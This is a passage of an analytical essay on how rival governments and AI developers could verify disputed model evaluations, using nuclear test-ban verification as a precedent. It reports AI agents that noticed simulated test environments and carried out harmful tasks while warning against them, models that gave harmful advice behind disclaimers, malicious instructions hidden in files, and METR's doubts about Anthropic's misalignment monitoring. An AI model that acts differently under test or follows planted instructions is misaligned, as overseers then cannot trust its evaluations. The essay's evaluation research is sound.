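If the logs don't explain why two laboratories got different scores, the laboratories can run the test again together. Most of the work is agreeing on the method beforehand, when neither side has seen a result and both have less reason to bend the method in their favor. Once CAISI and DeepSeek had published their scores for V4, each could tell which tools and token budget favored its own score, so any argument about method was also an argument about who had been right.

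Suppose CAISI and DeepSeek had agreed to rerun the tasks on which their results differed. They would have had to decide whether to measure V4 at its best or compare it with other models on equal terms, and then write a protocol for that purpose. Both would have needed the complete logs, because a party that sees only the total can't check it. They would also have had to agree on what each possible outcome would mean. For example, CAISI might accept that its budget had been too tight if doubling it raised V4's score by at least 4 points, and DeepSeek might drop the complaint if the score rose by less than 1 point.

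Agreeing beforehand on what the results would mean is difficult, because each side has to say what would change its mind. Without that agreement, either side can explain away an unwelcome result. If V4 scored higher with DeepSeek's tools than with CAISI's, DeepSeek could say that the American tools had held the model back. CAISI could reply that DeepSeek had trained V4 to suit its own tools and that the model would do worse with any others. The scores would fit both explanations, so the parties would need to plan a further test to decide between them, perhaps with tools that neither had made.

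A joint test can also produce agreement on a wrong result. Two laboratories that use the same faulty answer key will get the same faulty score, and readers will trust it more because both reported it.

### The Network's three exercises

Between November 2024 and July 2025 the Network published three joint exercises, which are the best public record of how governments repeat tests together. The exercises are still good evidence about the method, which was mainly what the members were studying. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

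| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, unnamed |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; two hacking benchmarks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
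| Who ran the models | The three leaders | Singapore and the UK; Australia and Japan in one language each | Singapore, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office; France and South Korea ran variations |

The easiest benchmark in the pilot was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The three institutes prompted the model in much the same way, with eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore got 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that picks the final answer out of its text. After these were fixed, Singapore's score was 96.2 per cent.

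The British score was 94.8. If the published margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, the remaining gap between Britain and the United States has an E_n of about 1, the threshold at which metrologists would keep looking for errors. The institutes described the results as aligned and reported no further search. They had also debugged while able to see each other's scores, whereas a national measurement institute with an odd result is told only that the result is odd. Singapore's fault was real, and nothing suggests that its team steered its result towards the American score. But laboratories that stop looking for errors once their scores match will miss the errors they share.

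The institutes' scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. This gap came from the instructions given to the model, not from a bug. The American team had told the model to reason before answering and had spent longer improving its instructions, while the others had kept theirs basic. The institutes could explain the gap but had no grounds for correcting anyone's score. They discussed registering experiments in advance, which would have revealed the different instructions before the test.

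### Graders and judges

The multilingual exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so Singapore had another language model grade them as acceptable or not. Native speakers at each institute then checked the grades. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the native speakers disagreed with the grading model on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5 per cent.

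Typically the model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the grader passed the response because of the warning. In one case the user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man, and the model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader passed this response, but the human reviewer did not. If every institute had relied on the automated grader alone, they would all have agreed, and most would have overestimated the models' safety.

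Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. Some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had only a few reviewers. Occasionally the question was flawed. The Canadian team found that a prompt meant to invite copyright infringement of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was harmless in Canada, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. The institutes had never agreed on whose law applied, a problem that better software would not have solved.

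The agent test was harder to grade. Agents received simulated tools, such as a search function or a way to send money, and tasks that were openly criminal, carelessly worded, or innocent except for a malicious instruction hidden in a file. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely on an average of 46 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 per cent. The two automated graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives average disagreement rates of about 23 and 28 per cent. Two institutes that used different graders could therefore easily report different safety scores for the same behaviour.

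Some of these disputes were about definitions. If an agent started on a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, people generally failed it for having begun, while some graders passed it because it had not finished. The institutes also disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, so the pass rate did not separate excessive caution from actual harm. The French team recommended looking at each type of task separately.

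A grader that works in one test may not work in the next. Disagreement in Kiswahili was low in the multilingual exercise, but in the agent test, which used different graders, Kiswahili was among the languages with the highest disagreement, along with Telugu and Hindi.

### Changing one setting at a time

The hacking part of the agent test is the most useful model for a dispute like the one over V4. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran these tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They started with a common baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Then they divided up the settings and varied each one while holding the rest constant.

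Neither removing one of the agent's tools nor rewording the prompt made a significant difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One agent often ran out of tokens on the harder benchmark, but it still mostly failed with 5 million tokens. Seah and colleagues cautioned that a more capable model might use the extra tokens well, so this result would not transfer to V4. CAISI and DeepSeek could still have used the same procedure, raising V4's token budget to find out how much it mattered.

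Agreeing on a set-up beforehand also saved work. In the hacking part of the multilingual exercise, the members aligned their prompts and software at the start because of problems in the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with speeding up the review.

Testers who share a set-up also share its faults. In the agent test, the agents ran into bugs in the virtual machines (simulated computers) on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. Ten attempts at each task reduce random error but don't correct for such bugs, which the institutes found by examining the transcripts. The Kimi K3 escape in August 2026 is a similar case if AISI was right to blame the set-up, because anyone else who used that environment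 would have had the same weakness in their test.

Joint authorship doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Nine institutions took part in the exercise, but Seah and colleagues' paper contradicts itself on how temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two hacking agents. In their analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and barely affected Model F. Their list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeated the error.

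### Who runs the model

An institute can take part in a joint test without running the model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each member did in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools each time. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether that was by choice. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the model and having each one lead at least one part of the work.

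This division of labour may be sensible between allies, but it would be a serious defect in a dispute, because a party that supplies questions and marks answers still has to take the other side's word for what happened in between. That problem did not arise in the exercises, because none of them began with two governments defending rival findings and nobody's reputation depended on Llama's results in school mathematics. The exercises show that institutes on good terms can find the causes of a discrepancy within weeks.

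The United States did not take part in the agent test, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise published by the whole Network. Some members have since tested in pairs. South Korea and Singapore examined how agents leak data during routine office work (Werner, 2026, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*). Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3.

### Two allies test a Chinese model

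Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, with an update on 12 August. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, well below the leading US models but above GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent and had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models had succeeded in six and seven. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes concluded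 only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

These results are less precise than they look. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on it and based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench's 41 tasks all involve flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The other models' overall scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so the institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. But that margin mostly reflects the number of tasks and doesn't account for how Kimi K3 would do at the kinds of hacking they left out.

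Britain's involvement makes the finding more credible than it would be from CAISI alone, given the doubts about CAISI's independence. But the two institutes belong to allied countries and published a single set of scores rather than one each. They also tested a Chinese model without China's participation, so nobody from China helped to choose the tests or agreed beforehand on what a score of 32 per cent would mean. The assessment therefore shows that Britain and the United States agree about Kimi K3, but it gives China little reason to agree with them.

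### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union once ran a joint test while they were open adversaries. They disagreed about the size of nuclear explosions. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they were keeping to the limit.

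American analysts had to judge Soviet tests from seismic stations outside the country. An underground explosion shakes the earth, and a distant station records the strength of the waves as a magnitude, m. Seismologists convert this into a yield, q, in kilotons, using the formula

m = a + b log q + β.

The constants a and b come from earlier explosions of known size, and β corrects for the rock at the test site. The United States had worked out its constants from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear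 Testing Treaties* (1988) explained to Congress.

An analyst who leaves out β gets an estimate 10^(β/b) times the true yield. For example, in 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, where the rock absorbs less seismic energy than Nevada's. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

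When the limit took effect in April 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests far above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction. It recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet bomb. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look illegal, and through the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

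According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid a confrontation, making apparent 300-kiloton violations count as compliant. Scientists who thought the correction was too small attributed the need for it to geology. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* calibrated the Soviet site with a different type of wave and confirmed a large bias. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) concluded that the accusations of cheating were wrong.

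The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over it. One would expect this if both countries tested close to the limit, because random error will push the estimates for about half of all 150-kiloton explosions above it.

Each side could have settled the value of β by giving the other the true yields of a few past explosions. The treaty provided for such an exchange, but only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify a treaty they thought the United States could not verify. Many experts also doubted the value of yields that the Soviet government had merely declared.

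### What the two explosions settled

In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats resolve this circular dispute. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they proposed that each country explode a bomb at its own site while the other's scientists measured it there. The two governments signed the agreement in May 1988. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August and the one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

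Each side brought the technique it preferred. The Americans brought CORRTEX, and the White House hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of the method, according to a 1988 statement (Reagan Library, 1988). Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The method requires the host's full cooperation, because an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

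In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the treaty limit, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismic stations, which American officials had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. US officials replied that the bomb was clearly below the limit. Their reply was defensible because CORRTEX can be wrong by 30 per cent, but a similar allowance for error would have cleared the Soviet tests of violating the treaty.

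Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion. The US government refused to release its official data on that test, although van der Vink and Paine say Moscow had given permission. Outsiders therefore could not check the most important comparison.

The experiment settled how the two countries would verify the treaty, but it never produced a ruling on the old accusations. They ratified the treaty on 11 December 1990, with a protocol that included seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). In February 1990 the US government stopped calling the violations "likely" and wrote that past evidence had suggested some. By then a Soviet journal had published the yields of many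 earlier tests, and Ringdal (1989) found that seismic waves recorded in Norway could match such figures very accurately. He also found that the correction differed between the two ends of a single Soviet test area, so one calibrated explosion could not have corrected the estimates for all the tests.

Soviet participants valued the personal contact most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led their technical team in Nevada, considered it more important than any procedure. Van der Vink and Paine, however, argue that the quarrel was largely spurious, and that officials who opposed a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX because it is useless for detecting secret tests. Neither was neutral, since Paine worked for a group that had sued for the experiment's data and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But they quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy.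 The science needed to correct the American estimates was mostly available in 1977. The joint test came a decade later, when relations had thawed and both governments wanted a settlement.

### From explosions to models

The software around a model resembles the rock under a test site. Both change the reading without changing the thing being measured, so a tester who ignores them will attribute the result to the wrong cause. But the rock at a given site affects every bomb in roughly the same way, while software affects each model differently. If CAISI's set-up did lower V4's results more than Opus 4.6's, a correction worked out on one model may be wrong for the next.

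The yield of a bomb is also a single physical quantity. CORRTEX and seismology were two ways of estimating it, and combining independent methods improves the estimate. Combining three seismic methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 reduces the error to a factor of about 1.5. The three SQuAD2.0 scores in the Network's pilot cannot be combined like this, because they measure what the model does under different instructions. A joint AI test can establish how many of a given set of tasks a model solves with given tools and a given budget. If the parties use it to judge how capable the model is, they will argue again about which tasks matter.

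AI agents, unlike bombs, can also react to being tested. In the Network's agent test, agents occasionally noticed that their surroundings were simulated, and some carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in real life. Two governments watching the test together would have recorded the same misleading behaviour.

Speed is a practical difficulty. Nine months passed between the summit that commissioned the Joint Verification Experiment and the second explosion, which did no harm because the geology of Kazakhstan would not change in that time. CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind the US frontier. A joint test at the pace of 1988 would have produced its results after people had lost interest in the model. AISI and CAISI needed only a week for Kimi K3, but they had worked together before and had no opponent to satisfy. Rival governments would have to agree on a protocol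 before the model existed and keep it ready for use.

Repeating a test together is in one respect much easier with an open AI model than with a nuclear bomb, because each side can run the test in its own country. The Soviet Union had to fly its scientists to Nevada to measure a bomb that could explode only once. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each run ExploitBench on an open model such as Kimi K3 under the same protocol, then exchange logs. To test a closed model, they would need its developer's permission.

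## Judging claims when the evidence is secret

A developer may have good reasons to refuse that permission, and people keep other kinds of evidence secret too. A description of how to break a cipher would prove that the cipher is weak, but it would also teach criminals to break it. Intelligence agencies classify intercepts and sensor readings because these could show an adversary what the agencies can see. Details of how a company trains its models would help its competitors. The public therefore often gets a finding without the evidence for it, and anyone who doubts the finding has nothing to compare or rerun.

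The usual compromise is to show all the evidence to a few people, or some of it to everyone.

| Form of access | Who sees what | What an outsider can infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential briefing | Officials of a second government see some or all of the evidence | A second set of officials accepts the claim | Whether they checked it or took it on trust |
| Reviewer with unredacted files | A few named people see the developer's internal report | Whether the public version misleads, and in which direction | By how much |
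| Pooled sensor data | Every member government sees the same readings | Whether something happened, and roughly how large it was | The cause, if the signal is weak |
| Anonymised results | Everyone sees the scores but not the models' names | How common a fault is | Which model has it |

Bayes' rule shows how far a confirmation from an insider should move an outsider:

odds after = odds before × P(confirmation if the claim is true) / P(confirmation if the claim is false).

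Suppose a careful reviewer would confirm 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 19, so an outsider who began at even odds should end up 95 per cent sure that a confirmed claim is true. A government that merely repeats an ally's claims would confirm false ones about as often as true ones, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and its confirmation adds almost no evidence.

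Outsiders also need to know whether anyone could have suppressed an unfavorable review. If a company hired five such reviewers, who worked independently, it would get at least one favorable review for 23 per cent of its false claims. If it published only one favorable review and hid the rest, the likelihood ratio would fall from 19 to about 4.

### The unnamed algorithms

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name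 the algorithms or publish their methods, and they had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when.

Britain confirmed the discovery between the two announcements. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms either. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

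On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It was unclear whether the American warning referred to that work until Whitehouse said in his statement that the two were "not in the same ballpark".

His word "valid" is stronger evidence if British mathematicians had worked through the attack themselves, but he did not describe any check. The NCSC has the staff to do one because it belongs to GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, and an official would be rash to vouch publicly for a result he had only heard about. His confirmation is therefore fairly good evidence for a reader who trusts GCHQ. A reader in Beijing would probably count the two agencies as one source. The NSA's own statements on cryptography have also been less trusted since 2013, when leaked documents suggested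 that it had put a back door into a government-approved random number generator.

Officials were less clear about how serious the weaknesses were. The three American bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, treated them as a disagreement within the US government.

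Both statements could be true. An attack that requires a government's resources may endanger state secrets but not bank accounts, and Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security". The NSA also warned that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later, a danger that can be serious without being immediate. The British prime minister's office combined the two positions, agreeing that the risk was serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

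Outsiders could not check this reading because they didn't know which algorithms were weak or what an attack would cost. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes even cybersecurity experts as struggling to judge the severity. Investors sold cryptocurrencies and bought shares in security companies. The companies that reported the findings did not disclose whether they affect elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin relies on.

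The insiders' actions are also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, so they presumably believe what they found. The NCSC advised "urgent action" but kept its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Perhaps it already thought those dates were early enough. Whitehouse complained that some organisations had treated them as optional.

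### Proving a secret without revealing it

Cryptographers can sometimes offer better evidence than anyone's word. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about earlier discoveries, explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify because, once the attacker shares the code, anyone can check that it recovers keys and forges signatures.

The attacker doesn't have to share the code or reveal anything about the method. A sceptic can create a new key pair, publish the public key and choose a random message. If the attacker returns a valid signature for that message, the attack almost certainly works, because the chance of guessing one is negligible.

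This test reveals which algorithm is broken, and the companies wanted to hide that too. It also fails for an attack that is faster than any earlier one but would still take centuries. The blog post gives the example of a result on AES, the most common cipher for stored and transmitted data. A computer-checked proof can help in such cases, but a human expert still has to check that the theorem has the right meaning.

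A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. In March 2026 Google researchers published one about a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. It let others verify how large a quantum computer the attack would need without seeing the details of the attack. Here too, the reader has to know which algorithm the statement is about.

If even the name must stay secret, the discoverer can publish a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the document that describes the attack. Once the discoverer releases the document, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. But a hash does not show that the attack works, so it would not have helped anyone decide what to do in December.

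Anthropic, by contrast, gave its lattice result to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government, then published it. Independent cryptographers could therefore examine the attack, and they concluded that it was not practical.

### A reviewer inside Anthropic

No such test exists for most findings about AI risk, because they depend on judgement. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It published a redacted version of the report and showed the internal version to METR, a private evaluator in Berkeley.

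In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but not for all of the same reasons. Anthropic had argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of harm. METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

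The difference matters because models keep getting more capable. If the risk is low only because the models are too weak to do much damage, the conclusion may not hold for the next release. If it is low because the models are well aligned and closely monitored, the conclusion might hold for longer. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree about the level of risk in July but disagree about what it will be the following year.

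METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. Someone who read only that report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. After reading METR's review, they would know to trust it less, but not how much less.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had explained that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but they do not address METR's doubts about the monitoring.

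Under the same announcement, METR staff received access much like an employee's. Six of them now work in Anthropic's offices, and the company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company can still make them redact sensitive details.

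METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had made a shorter disclosure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stating that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but these disclosures give them a rough idea of how much is missing.

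Access to private reports is useful because it can reveal uncertainty missing from the public versions. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, but in the private version it considered an overall figure above 2 plausible, as Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording may have been literally correct, but it sounded more certain than the company was, which outsiders could not have known without the private version.

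In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The two sides therefore nearly agreed on what Anthropic should do next, without Anthropic having to concede METR's point about the July models.

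*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has twice criticised Anthropic in print, but this weakens the argument only somewhat, because METR endorsed the company's main conclusion both times.

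Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, readers can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent.

The November assessment falls well short of that standard. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read the same files differently. The British confirmation had less of this problem, because competent mathematicians who study an attack normally agree on whether it works.

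### When nobody gets in

Outsiders have much less evidence to judge by when a developer or government shows its own to nobody. In September 2026 journalists reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would not submit new models to Britain's AISI, although both had earlier agreed to testing before deployment. AISI can still test a model after its release, as any customer can. But the public version usually has safety filters, so if AISI measured less hacking ability than the developer did, it could not easily tell whether the model was weaker or the filters had blocked it. The refusal is poor evidence that a model is dangerous, since a company might also refuse because it fears leaks or wants to avoid delay.

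CAICT, the research body under China's industry ministry, tests models but publishes most of its results without naming the models. Developers are probably more willing to take part if their models are anonymous. The results can show that a weakness is common in Chinese models, but they cannot confirm or refute an American finding about Kimi K3, because outsiders do not know which results, if any, belong to it. CAICT could reduce this problem by letting each developer publish its own results.

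In the distillation dispute, each side holds part of the evidence. American companies have records of who used their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the underlying logs, because they could expose customers' data and show offenders how the company catches them. The Chinese companies know what text they trained on, but that is a trade secret.

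The US judged in its advisory that Beijing probably knew of the activity. The evidence for this would most likely come from intelligence sources, which Washington would be reluctant to reveal. China replied with a general denial that did not address the particulars. Beijing would issue such a denial whether or not the charge was true, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is almost no evidence either way. The American accusation is a little more informative, since it names companies that could try to rebut it. But a company cannot easily rebut a claim about logs it has never seen, unless the two governments discuss the details in their own talks on AI.

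A technique called *private set intersection* could test part of the accusation. It lets two parties find which items appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Anthropic could enter the answers Claude gave the suspect accounts, and Moonshot could enter its training data. Many long exact matches would be hard to explain innocently. But a lack of matches would not clear Moonshot, which could have reworded the answers before training on them or left them out of its list. Someone both sides trusted would have to check that Moonshot's list was complete, and no such person has access today.

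### Shared sensors and the disputed event of 2020

Arms control has an institution that addresses this lack of common evidence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects readings from a planned network of more than 300 stations and laboratories around the world. The network monitors the ground, oceans and air for vibrations, and the atmosphere for radioactive material. The CTBTO analyses the readings and shares them with its member states, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to those states. The staff never have to accuse a member of cheating, which makes it easier for rival governments to host stations and accept the data.

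On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He added that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used *decoupling* to hide its activities. Decoupling means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the rock. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied that its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that a more detailed analysis had not changed this conclusion.

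Later that month another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nor test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw thought it was almost certainly an explosion and ruled out an earthquake or mining. Floyd confirmed that the station had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. But the CTBTO's system can reliably detect only nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these signals were far below that. He said that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

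The formula that seismologists used in the quarrel over 150 kilotons shows how little such a signal can prove. With constants commonly used for the hard rock at the old Soviet test site (a = 4.45 and b = 0.75), a magnitude of 2.75 gives

q = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) ≈ 0.005 kilotons,

or about 5 tonnes of TNT. This is a rough figure, because the constants come from much larger explosions. It also assumes that the explosive was packed tightly against the rock. In 1966 American scientists set off a nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the cavity had weakened the seismic waves by a factor of about 70. With that much decoupling, a bomb of several hundred tonnes or more could have produced the signal at Makanchi. The reading therefore fits DiNanno's account, but it also fits a small conventional blast, and Floyd's statement left open a natural cause as well.

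The shared stations could not show the rest of the American case, including the claim that China had prepared for such tests. Other governments had to take it on trust, and they had reason to be cautious because evidence of Chinese tests would have suited President Trump's policy. In October 2025 he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. China denied the accusation and called it a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

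Inspectors might have found more, but the treaty allows them to visit a suspected site only after it enters into force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it. An inspection in 2026 would also have come almost six years after the event, when most of the short-lived radioactive traces would have decayed. The Joint Verification Experiment worked because each government invited the other's scientists before the explosion.

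The shared data did narrow the dispute by making a large, undisguised test on that date very hard to believe in. Once Yeaw had named the Makanchi station, seismologists in other countries could examine the same recording. The distillation dispute has no equivalent of that station. The CTBTO could also state the size below which its system might miss an explosion. METR had a similar worry about Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment, but nobody has worked out how serious a problem those methods could overlook.

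## Writing down exactly where experts differ

Experts can look at the same evidence and still disagree, as METR and Anthropic did about why the risk from Anthropic's models was low. More data may not help if they disagree about what the data mean. They can still jointly write down which points they dispute and why, so that others can see how much of the conflict is real. European food law requires scientists to do this.

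### The duty to explain a disagreement

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on food risks. National institutes and other EU agencies often assess the same substances, and their conclusions sometimes conflict with EFSA's. Article 30 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) requires EFSA to watch for opinions that may diverge from its own and to contact the body responsible. The two must then share their information, identify the contentious points and try to resolve them. If they fail, they must publish a joint report on the contested issues, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the divergence, including differences of method.

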